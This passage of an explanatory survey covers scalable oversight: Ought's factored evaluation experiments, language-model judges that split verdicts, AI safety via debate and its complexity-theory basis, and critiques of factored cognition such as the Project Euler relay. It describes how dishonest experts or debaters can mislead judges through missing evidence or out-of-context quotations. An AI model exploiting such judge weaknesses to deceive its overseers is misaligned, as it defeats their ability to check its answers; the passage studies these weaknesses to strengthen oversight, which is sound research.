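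The study also did not show that the second layer of argument helped. The method classified 33 of 51 claims correctly at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2, and Ought acknowledged that it could not tell whether the two depths differed. Some depth-2 judges also had an advantage, since they could see up to 600 characters while depth-1 judges saw 400. This comparison mattered most because the induction depends on each added layer extending what judges can check.

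The weakest-step rule also rejects more true claims as trees grow. If judges pass each sound step 81 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a true claim with 4.2 steps has a 41 per cent chance of surviving (0.81 to the power of 4.2), which is about the recall that Ought measured. Ought hoped that depth-5 trees would eventually give reliable verdicts on a larger range of claims. If each claim still rested on about 3.2 subclaims, such a tree would have around 150 steps, and hardly any true claim would survive. To keep recall near 40 per cent, judges would have to pass 99.4 per cent of sound steps. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, but nobody has shown that they become easy enough to reach that rate.

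The choice of claims also limits what the study can show. Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose wrote both the claims and the trees, and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Ought took the mixed results as some reassurance that it had not simply picked convenient cases.

### What the judges got wrong

To find out why errors happened, the team read the trees that the method misclassified when it used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. The method had accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones.

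In eight of the nine false claims, judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the tree connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert could object only with quotations, which can't show that evidence is missing.

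Eight of the nine also contained steps that were short but still too complex. Judges had to weigh fine points of wording or decide how a rebuttal affected the evidence.

Other errors came from quotations that were misleading out of context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the group "rich kids" and "brats". A judge who saw only these quotations could reasonably give the claim a probability above 60 per cent. Someone who had read the whole review would put it below 10 per cent, because several remarks imply that the group is older, including one that mentions a college graduate. These remarks were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, but the rebuttal was limited to 200.

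The method had a similar problem with true claims. In six of the twelve it rejected, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. One review praised a film by describing at length the small humiliations its heroine suffers, though no sentence in the description sounds like praise by itself. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees also contributed in eight of the twelve cases.

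Ought proposed letting rebuttals include claims of their own, supported by quotations and open to further rebuttal. This would let an objector point out missing evidence. Ought also suggested simplifying the steps, training judges better, having several people check each main claim, and using deeper trees when evidence is spread out. It tested none of these remedies. Under the weakest-step rule, deeper trees would also create more chances to reject a true claim, so they would help only if individual verdicts became much more reliable.

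### What happened after January 2020

Ought had hoped to move on to whole collections of books, but it later wrote that it had ended the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. In the list of posts on its website, the film-review report is followed by a $3.8 million fundraising announcement and then by Elicit, a software tool.

Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on alignment research, left the only comment under Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). He asked whether this was the final update, what had happened, and what it implied for alignment schemes built on factored cognition. The results did not seem very conclusive to him, and he could not find any of the further experiments that Ought had talked about. As of September 2025, nobody had replied.

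Ought gave a partial explanation in its *AMA*, a public question session in August 2022. The team recalled that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the method was wrong or the task was unsuitable. Their findings seemed to depend heavily on assumptions about the task and were unlikely to hold in real use. They expected to learn more from a product, because its users would determine which tasks mattered.

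Elicit began as a tool for forecasters. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still listed factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate as "yet unproven approaches" that machine learning would probably need to outperform humans at judgmental forecasting. That December, Ought announced in *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* that it was adding features based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. By 2022 Elicit had become an assistant for reviewing scientific papers, and more than 45,000 people had tried it.

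Ought kept the idea of splitting questions in its product, Elicit. To find out whether a study was double-blind, a system could ask whether the participants were blinded, then whether there was a placebo, which paragraphs mention placebos, and whether a given paragraph states that there was one. These small tasks produce an answer, and no malicious expert is trying to get a wrong one accepted, so Elicit's popularity doesn't show whether factored evaluation can withstand deception. Ought's human experiments didn't show whether the method works either.

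### When language models do the judging

Splitting up a verdict has since become common in evaluating language models. *Prosa* (Malaquias et al., 2026) describes several systems in which a model judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion in a list instead of one overall score. Developers use these verdicts to compare models and to supply rewards for training. The criteria usually aren't split any further, so these lists test only part of Ought's idea, which was to keep splitting until every piece was easy.

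Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, tested whether the splitting itself improves accuracy. They used material that human experts had already graded, beginning with attempts to replicate research papers. In one case the judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether a submission met each of 116 criteria. It did this in a single call, in separate calls that each covered a few criteria, or in a single call with the combined computing budget of the separate calls.

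The researchers measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The single call scored 0.604, or 0.598 with the larger budget, while the separate calls scored 0.789. The improvement therefore came from giving each call fewer decisions, not from extra computation. With separate calls, the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored higher (0.75) than the stronger Opus 4.6 did when it judged everything in one call (0.68).

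The gains were smaller elsewhere. On legal documents that lawyers had graded, Opus 4.8 scored 0.655 with separate calls and 0.628 with a single call given the full budget. On 22 questions about possible bias in clinical trials, the weakest model improved from 0.340 to 0.416, but the stronger ones gained nothing because 22 questions did not overload them. Splitting also helped little or not at all when a judge could check each item by reading it directly, as with some code changes.

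These judges had a large advantage over Ought's participants because each call included the full submission. The experiment supports dividing up the decisions, but it doesn't show that judges can do without the whole text. In one comparison, judging one criterion per call also gave lower agreement than judging criteria in groups of 32 (a kappa of 0.73 versus 0.86) and used about 23 times as much input.

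Splitting a judgment into parts can be useful even when it doesn't raise accuracy. *SESSE* (2026) describes a method that breaks a model judge's overall verdict into subquestions based on the judge's own past errors. For capable judges, the method was not significantly more or less accurate than judging the answer as a whole, but the separate verdicts showed where an answer failed. The method did worse on code and reasoning, because small subquestions could not determine whether a program would run or whether a derivation was correct from beginning to end.

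The way the verdicts are combined also matters. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports that splitting an evaluation into parts failed when the parts were added into one score, but succeeded when they were used to sort answers into groups. In one test, choosing answers with the same judge's scores did either 10 percentage points worse than a majority vote or 6.7 points better, depending only on the rule for using the scores. If a developer trains a system on the average of seven measures, the system can make up for a serious failure on one by doing well on the rest. Ought's weakest-step rule prevents this, but it also rejected more than half of the true claims about film reviews.

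## What does debate propose, and why might it reach beyond its judge?

Factored evaluation needs a judge for every question in the tree, and many of Ought's trees grew too large to finish. In debate, two AI systems argue about a question before a single judge. Each tries to steer the argument to a point where the other is wrong, and the judge reads only the line of argument they followed.

### The rules of the game

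Irving and colleagues designed the game for systems that answer questions. Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The judge might be told to choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains exactly what the other loses.

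The model trains by self-play, arguing both sides of each debate, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to win. As the model improves, so does its opponent, so the two stay about equally matched. People could not judge every debate, so developers would train another model to predict human verdicts, as they do in RLHF. This predictor can be weaker than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. After training, the debate is optional, because users need only the model's opening answer.

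Neither debater has to defend an assigned side, unlike a lawyer or a member of a school debating team. The two may even give the same answer. A debater can claim that nobody can settle the question, but must then defend that claim against an opponent who tries to settle it.

A zero-sum reward gives each debater a reason to expose the other's lies. If the debaters instead shared a reward for both being honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies, because the judge has no independent test of honesty.

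### The bet on refutation

Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie in this game than to refute a lie. If that is true, a liar loses to a competent opponent, and training pushes both debaters towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting. The claim fails, for example, if a false argument is so long that neither debater can find the flaw in it.

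"AI safety via debate" first gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The debate has narrowed the judge's task from choosing among destinations all over the world to checking how long the express service takes.

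If she had stopped early, she would have chosen Bali after the second statement, Alaska after the third and Bali again after the fourth. The debate should therefore continue until one side sees no way to change her mind, even if she feels sure much earlier.

Alice also can't respond to Bali by switching to Hawaii. Switching might be helpful in a normal conversation, but here it concedes that Alaska was not the best answer, so she loses. The rule makes sense for training because a model that loses this way learns to open with Hawaii.

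A debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. Otherwise each side would have to answer every point, and the debate would again branch into a tree of arguments. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find this rule unnatural. Suppose Bob makes one moving argument and one dull one, and Alice proves that the dull one was misleading. The judge should choose Alice, but may still believe the moving argument. If a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, the debaters can state their confidence in each, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only when the debater using it has overstated it.

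### Judging a digit from six pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the game on images because dialogue systems in 2018 were too weak for debates in ordinary language. They also had no debaters more capable than a human judge, so as a substitute they gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Later studies do the same with texts that only the debaters can read, and call this information asymmetry.

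The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from only four or six pixels, chosen at random from the non-black parts of the image. Both debaters saw the whole digit. The researchers told one to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The debaters took turns revealing a non-black pixel, and they could choose which pixel to show but could not lie about it. The honest debater got credit for an image only if it could win whichever wrong digit its opponent argued for.

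| Judge's accuracy | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate in which the liar need not name a digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate in which the liar names a digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Most of the improvement with four pixels came from making the liar commit to a digit. A liar that has named its digit must make every pixel fit that digit, while an uncommitted liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit. The successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s. For example, a 5 was easy to pass off as an 8. OpenAI suggests that the ban on revealing black pixels may explain this, since a black pixel where an 8 should be white would disprove the lie.

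The experiment shows that honesty can have an advantage when both sides play well, but it shows little about training. The debaters were search programs that had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move. The comparison with random pixels also doesn't separate the effect of debate from the effect of choosing pixels deliberately. An honest helper choosing all the pixels alone might have raised accuracy too, but the experiment did not test that.

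They also built a website on which people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. The judge can't see the photograph, and each debater may reveal one pixel in the whole debate. In one example, Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to lie, says it is a blade of grass next to a dog. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob then needs another lie to explain why it doesn't.

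Alice can describe a pixel's colour without revealing it. If her description is false, Bob can use his pixel to prove it, so if he doesn't, he is admitting that she is right, and the pixel doesn't have to be revealed. In informal games, the researchers found lying extremely difficult, but they left formal tests for later.

### What a quick check can settle

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them as they get larger.

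P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Sorting a list, for example, is in P. For a list of 50 items, the square of the size is only 2,500.

For an example from NP, suppose someone has to load 50 parcels into two vans so that both loads weigh the same. There are about 1.1 quadrillion ways to do it (2 to the power of 50), and no known method finds an equal split quickly in every case. But if an adviser proposes a split, the judge only has to add up the weights in each van and compare the totals.

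An adviser who claims that no equal split exists has nothing similar to show the judge, but a second adviser can try to prove the claim wrong. If the claim is false, an opponent who is good enough can produce an equal split for the judge to check. If the opponent produces nothing, she has reason to accept the claim.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can reuse memory but not time, so a program with modest memory may run for a very large number of steps. PSPACE includes everything in P and NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger, although nobody has proved this.

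Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. The questions that H can settle then depend on the help it gets:

| Help for the judge | Claim about a question *q* | Class | Similar form of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts *q* | P | Imitation |
| One adviser supplies *x* | There exists an *x* such that H accepts *q* and *x* | NP | Reinforcement learning from verdicts |
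| Alice supplies *x*, Bob replies with *y* | There exists an *x* such that for all *y*, H accepts | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | A game with two moves |
| Alice and Bob alternate for polynomially many moves | There exists, for all, there exists, and so on | PSPACE | Debate |

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of complexity classes above NP, in which each extra move by a debater adds a level. The simplest holiday debate has two moves. Alice claims that there exists a destination such that, for all rivals Bob might name, hers is at least as good, so the judge only has to compare two places.

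### A formula that two opponents can settle

A small number puzzle has the same pattern. Each of *x*, *y* and *z* must be 1, 2 or 3. The claim is that there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* with *x* + *y* + *z* = 6.

Alice defends the claim and Bob attacks it. Alice chooses *x*, because the claim needs only one *x* that works. The claim has to hold for every *y*, so Bob chooses a *y* that he hopes will break it. Alice then chooses *z*, and the judge adds up the three numbers.

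The claim is true, because Alice can open with 2 and answer Bob's 1, 2 or 3 with 3, 2 or 1, reaching 6 every time. Her other openings can fail. If she opens with 1, Bob can say 1, and she would need a 4. If she opens with 3, Bob can say 3, and she would need a 0. If the total had to be 8, Bob could always win by saying 1, because Alice could then reach at most 7. In both versions, the debater who is right can force a win in front of a judge who can only add.

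A single adviser could also prove the first claim, by writing down *x* = 2 and a reply to each of Bob's three moves. But if each side made 20 moves, this list would have to cover 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of moves by Bob, while a debate would still contain only 40 numbers. Some games have a short rule that replaces the list, but nobody knows of one that works for such formulas in general.

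By a standard textbook result, every problem in PSPACE can be written as such a formula, with polynomially many alternations and a quick check at the end. This directly implies the theorem of Irving and colleagues that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer when the debaters play optimally in a polynomially long debate.

They illustrate the theorem by counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to give a count for each half, and says four for 1–8 and three for 9–16. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice then says that 9–12 contains one prime and 13–16 contains two. Bob disputes 13–16, then 15–16, and finally the number 15. The judge only has to check a few sums and see that 15 is 3 × 5. A dispute about a billion numbers would take about 30 such steps.

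The same halving can settle a dispute about a long simulation. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. But this works only if the simulation involves no chance. Otherwise Alice could choose outcomes that are each possible but that together lead to an extremely unlikely result. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

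### Why one adviser is not enough

In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a judge who asks partly random questions can check any claim in PSPACE with the help of one all-powerful adviser, even if she doesn't trust the adviser. This seems to make the second debater unnecessary.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain that it doesn't, because Shamir's method needs an exact mathematical definition of the task. The method fails in general if the computation has to consult a black box, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. Human judgement is one such source. If a contract is good only when people would find its clauses fair, no formula can replace asking them. Efficient checking is still possible in such cases if two advisers compete.

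In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano added cross-examination to debate, which lets one debater challenge any single step of the other's reasoning. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, this extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

### The whole tree or one path through it

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they argue that both reach the complexity class PSPACE. Another standard definition of PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve by splitting them repeatedly, to a polynomial depth. Amplification splits problems in this way.

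In the puzzle with three numbers, a worker at the top would ask three assistants whether the claim holds, giving each a different value of *x* (1, 2 or 3). She says yes if any of them does. Each assistant asks three others about *y* and says yes only if all three do. Each of those asks three more about *z*. The 27 workers at the bottom each check one sum, whereas the judge of a debate checks only one sum in total.

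A tree that splits every question into *q* parts and has *d* levels ends in *q* to the power of *d* small questions. With 100 parts and three levels, that is a million. Li and colleagues point out that exploring the whole tree takes time proportional to this number. In a debate, Alice states 100 subclaims and Bob disputes one. Alice supports that one with 100 more, and after three levels the judge has one small question to decide.

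The judge can rely on one path out of a million only because an opponent chose it. If another part of Alice's argument were weaker, Bob should have attacked that part. A path chosen at random, or by a poor debater, is much weaker evidence. Irving and colleagues compare judging a debate to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't judge the moves, but the result is still some evidence of who is the better player.

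Like debate, amplification doesn't require people to work through the whole tree, since a trained model answers the subquestions. But a person, or a model that imitates her, still has to think of the right subquestions. In debate, a system that may be far more capable than the judge looks for the weak point. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to find the important ones.

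Debates can also be shallower than amplification. Suppose there are 1,024 holiday destinations and a person can compare only two at a time. Amplification would need ten levels of comparisons, like a knockout tournament, while a debate needs only one comparison, between Alice's choice and the best alternative Bob can find. The difference disappears if developers train the question-asking part of the amplified system to expose bad answers, because that part would then behave much like a debater.

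### How much does the judge have to read?

Even a single line of argument can be too long for a judge to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how little she can read and still judge correctly. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits (binary digits) that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict. She may read bits of both the input and the debate, and the honest debater must be able to win against any strategy. The definition does not limit the length of the debate.

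The proof uses cross-examination. Suppose the answer depends on a calculation with about a million simple steps, each of which combines two earlier bits into a new one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to find out which step he means, since 20 binary digits are enough to number a million steps. To check whether Alice's result for that step follows, she reads the result and the two bits that went into it, which brings her total to 23 bits.

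If Alice's final answer is right and her work is honest, Bob has no faulty step to name. If her answer is wrong, she must have made a mistake somewhere, and Bob can point to it. For a calculation with *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

The same method can shorten the judge's own work. In the 2018 version, she has to run a polynomial-time check on the debate. Alice can write out every step of that check too, and Bob can name the step he disputes. This idea leads to the main theorem, that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's size are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus an advice string of polynomial length that can depend on the input's size but not its content.

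The judge can't do much better than this. If every bit of an *n*-bit input can affect the answer, she has to read at least log₂ *n* bits, and choosing at random what to read saves her at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that an input of a million bits would require only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. Twenty is roughly the base-2 logarithm of a million, but the theorem allows any fixed multiple of that logarithm. If the number of steps in the judge's original check were the square of the input's size, their method would give a bound of about 43 bits, which is still tiny compared with a million.

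The theorem counts only what the judge reads. Alice may have to write out an enormous calculation, and the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the judge reaches her verdict. A human judge, or a large language model in her place, has no list of steps to cross-examine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list these as open problems, along with how to count appeals to human values and whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

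In the wage subsidy example, a judge could settle in this way whether a script added up a column correctly. But reading 23 bits would not settle whether firms that applied for the subsidy are comparable with firms that didn't, which is a matter of judgement.

### What the theorems take for granted

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. The results are meant to show that the limits on what debate can achieve could come from the models and how well developers can train them, rather than from supervision. Even this conclusion depends on strong assumptions about the debaters and the judge.

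**Optimal play.** The theorem covers debaters who never miss a winning move. Real models will miss some, and Irving and colleagues had no proof that debaters who play almost optimally are almost honest. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Once both debaters are honest, they may forget how to catch lies, and one of them can then win for a while by lying. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that the theory predicts accurate supervision only after training has converged. Their own tests used models without such training, so the results are only a proxy for debate between trained models.

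Training may also fail to find a winning strategy that exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standards in advance and have to learn them from her verdicts. On some problems the paper constructs, two debaters who compete never learn the right answers, while two who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Language models may have an advantage over these debaters, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues argued in 2023 that they have already learned a lot about human judgement before debate training begins. But the result shows that competition isn't always the best way to learn from a judge.

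**Unlimited computing power.** In the dispute about primes, Bob has to be able to count the primes himself to tell which half contains the lie, although the debate spares the judge this work. For numbers with 100 binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues knew of takes roughly 2 to the power of 50 steps.

Lechner and colleagues doubt that future AI systems will have this kind of advantage. Such systems will run on physical computers, which are unlikely to solve the hardest problems in NP quickly, let alone those in PSPACE. They think AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has probably learned which patterns occur in nature rather than how to solve a problem of this difficulty. They expect the main advantage of AI systems to be what they have learned about the world, so they think a theory of oversight should focus on learning. This argument weakens the comparison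 with PSPACE more than it weakens debate itself, since a judge also needs help with systems that know more than she does.

**The judge must be right about simple facts.** The program H never makes a mistake, and a human judge must be as reliable at least on the last point in dispute. Sometimes she can do this without understanding the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The dispute narrows to whether free functors are unique, given that a free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. Someone who has never heard of functors can see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues admit that readers may find this example unsettling, and that only experiments can show how well people judge such disputes.

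Even rare mistakes by the judge can cause many mistakes by the model. In ordinary online learning, where the model is given an answer after each guess, its error rate can fall to roughly the share of those answers that are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that learning from debate can be much more sensitive to errors. For any constant *d* greater than 1, there are problems that a model can learn with *d* mistakes if the judge is perfect, but on which *k* wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes that grows with *d* times *k*. The model's error rate can therefore remain many times higher than the judge's.

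Some questions also depend on many pieces of evidence rather than a single final fact. A verdict on the wage subsidy may depend on twelve studies, none of which is decisive. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works well if the pieces of evidence combine by a simple rule such as addition, but Irving and colleagues were unsure whether it works in general.

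Because the three proposals give people different jobs, they can fail for different reasons:

| | Factored cognition, trained by amplification | Factored evaluation | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the answer | A person and copies of the model, each working on a small question | An expert or model that the judges don't trust | Each debater |
| What the judge sees | No separate judge; the person sees one question and the replies to her subquestions | Two answers to one small question, and verdicts on narrower questions | The question, both answers and one line of argument |
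| What earns reward | Matching the answer that the person and the copies reached together | Giving the answer that the judge prefers | Winning the judge's verdict |
| What must hold | People can split the question and combine the replies, and errors stay small | Subquestions lead down to comparisons that judges get right, even when an expert tries to mislead them | Lies are harder to sustain than to refute, training finds strong play, and the judge is right about the final point |

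## Can hard problems be cut into pieces that make sense on their own?

In both amplification and factored evaluation, a worker gets one small piece of a problem without the rest. The worker therefore has to be able to solve that piece without knowing the wider task. Goldhaber and Evans (2020) call such a piece self-contained in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. For example, a worker who gets one piece of a hard physics problem need not know that it involves physics. Few human teams work like this, because their members nearly always know what the project is for.

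Debate depends less on pieces that make sense on their own, because the debaters know the whole case. But the judge still has to settle the last disputed point without that knowledge.

### Why a willing team can still fail

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people are bad at splitting problems and that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people knows it. He wrote this as a deliberately one-sided rant and warned that his considered opinions are usually kinder. His main target was HCH, which he calls an infinite bureaucracy. HCH is an imaginary tree in which a person delegates to copies of herself without limit.

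Defenders of HCH answer that its workers all want to help, while real departments compete with one another. Wentworth replies that most real bureaucrats are decent people who want to help too. He thinks large organisations fail mainly because good interfaces are scarce. An interface is a short description of what one part of a project needs to know about another. A pizza chain that wants a phone app can give the iPhone version to one team and the Android version to another, because both can work from the same description of the ordering system. The split is still imperfect, since the Android team would waste effort if it never saw the iPhone team's designs.

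Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, but in those cases somebody has already found a good interface between the parts. He thinks new interfaces are hard to find. Factored cognition would need them for nearly every problem, and one subproblem that nobody can split could spoil the answer to the whole problem.

He also gives the example of a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what she wants and her lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects that an owner with legal training would write a much better contract than the two of them together. People have had this problem for centuries, along with strong financial reasons to solve it.

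Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH himself, thought Wentworth relied too much on the comparison with human organisations. He argued that economic theories of why firms are inefficient assume that the people in them have different interests. Without those differences, most of the inefficiency should disappear, and HCH also has unlimited free labour. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone schemed for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Free labour helps with the work on each piece of a problem, but much less if nobody knows how to divide the problem.

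Wentworth also describes a failure that no worker would intend. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores her question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If the message is persuasive, the worker above her passes it on. A very large tree would produce many such messages, and the ones that reached the top would be those people most wanted to repeat, whether or not they were true. Wentworth would be much more optimistic if the workers could run experiments, because they would then have evidence other than one another's opinions.

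### Knowledge that doesn't fit into a report

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Steve Byrnes compares the calculations inside models such as GPT-3 with those he thinks general intelligence requires. In a forum comment on factored cognition, he applied his view of the mind to splitting problems. He thinks of a person's understanding as a huge number of small routines that are mostly inactive, each of which runs when a certain cue appears.

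A programmer, for example, may believe that Python code runs the same way on Windows and on a Mac. This is false in some cases but does little harm, because her other mental routines alert her to exceptions. One is triggered when she sees a file path, which the two systems write differently.

Byrnes compares this to a team meeting. Someone may sit in silence for half an hour, then speak up when a colleague suggests an idea she tried last week without success. As he sees it, factored cognition makes her present a report at the start and leave, so she isn't there if something she knows becomes important later.

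This could easily happen with the report on the wage subsidy. A worker who summarises one study notices that the region changed its definition of employment halfway through. The change doesn't affect her own question, so she leaves it out of her summary. Two levels up, another worker compares the study with a survey that uses the old definition, and she has no reason to ask whether the definition changed.

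Some knowledge, usually called tacit knowledge, can't go into a report because the person who has it can't put it into words. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has described a version of the objection based on the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could solve very difficult problems immediately. When asked how, Ramanujan said he had asked himself what the answer should be, and that it should be a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on). It is hard to see which smaller questions anyone could have delegated to arrive at that thought.

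Insight also often requires long immersion in a problem. An engineer who replied to Wentworth agreed that ten people can design a more complex device than one person, but in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until their knowledge of the project overlaps heavily. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and only someone who knows about both will think of it. He expected a project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth as much time on it.

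People often don't know how to divide a problem well until they have thought about it for a long time, and by then they have done much of the work they wanted to delegate.

Amplification partly answers this. After several rounds of training, the workers near the top of the tree are models that have learned from all the earlier trees, rather than beginners with 15 minutes each, so immersion could take place during training instead of during the task. But those models learn from answers that earlier workers put together out of pieces, so the next model can't learn an insight from them if it never came up in any tree.

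### Forty puzzles, ten minutes at a time

Ought ran an experiment on this kind of work between September and November 2018, following an idea by Buck Shlegeris. It used puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. One puzzle is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to work on a puzzle, using a shared document for notes and an editor for code. A new player then took over both for ten minutes, and so on until someone found the correct answer, which the website could confirm.

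Goldhaber and Evans report that 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 puzzles and solved four. Some of the chains show what helped and what went wrong:

| Puzzle | Length of the chain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 attempts | Solved, with each player building on the last |
| Empty Chairs | 7 players | Unsolved, but with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 attempts | Wrong by only 0.00000001 |
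| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 players | Unsolved, with a one-line bug that probably contributed to the failure |

In the longest chain, the faulty line was still there when the last player took over. Finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes.

One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading them sometimes took his whole turn. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small, well-defined task. For example, one puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and he could write that without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

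Participants solved four of the 40 puzzles, but the experiment doesn't show that the method is as weak as this rate suggests, because many chains ended too early. Ought had earlier counted 281 attempts and about 47 hours of work, an average of 70 minutes per puzzle. Fifteen puzzles had fewer than five attempts, and so at most 40 minutes of work, while a player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes.

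In total, the relay solved four puzzles in 47 hours. One competent person would have solved about 31 in that time if every puzzle took the full 90 minutes. Part of the gap comes from the players, since Ought says some of them could not have solved such puzzles even alone. Most were also new to the format and worked with strangers, and players usually needed several turns to learn to prepare the work for the next person instead of racing for the answer. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" than working alone.

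The relay also differed from factored cognition in that every player could see the whole puzzle. At about the same time, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions that did split problems up, with participants seeing one small question at a time, generally for 90 seconds. Between seven and ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations took part in each session, mostly answering reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Exam questions that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long, so the group finished only a few. Ought was still confident that people could learn to solve them reliably with more time and practice. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

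Wentworth got a much bleaker account of the relay from a participant, who said that the notes were mostly useless, progress did not accumulate, and eventually one person would ignore the document and solve the puzzle alone. The published account is more mixed, as Prize Strings shows. Shah, on the other side of the argument, had expected the relay to struggle with hard puzzles. Before anyone had played, he guessed that one especially hard puzzle would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone, or over 1,500 players. He thought 45-minute puzzles were much more feasible.

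### How Christiano's replies hold up

Christiano and colleagues answered the general objection in 2018 by arguing that the division of labour doesn't have to be efficient, and that copies can work one after another and have no office politics. The experiments and the later arguments are relevant to each of these points.

**Efficiency.** A twelvefold slowdown would ruin a company, but it matters much less if the workers are fast, cheap copies of a model. The scheme fails, however, if the work doesn't accumulate. The 41 players on Pandigital Step Numbers had almost seven hours between them, and another 41 might have missed the same line. Shah notes that with two subquestions per worker, 100 rounds of amplification would approximate a group of 2 to the power of 100 workers, far more than any human organisation, but concedes that this is a reason for optimism only if each larger group does at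 least slightly better than the smaller one before it. Shah believes it would, partly because small teams usually beat individuals, whereas Wentworth thinks bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

**Working in sequence.** The relay tests this reply fairly directly. Players could build on earlier work when the previous player left a clear next step, but when progress required understanding the whole problem, notes were a poor substitute for having done that work. Notes can even do harm. Goldhaber and Evans mention a study in which each participant passed on advice about using a tool. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because she then experimented less.

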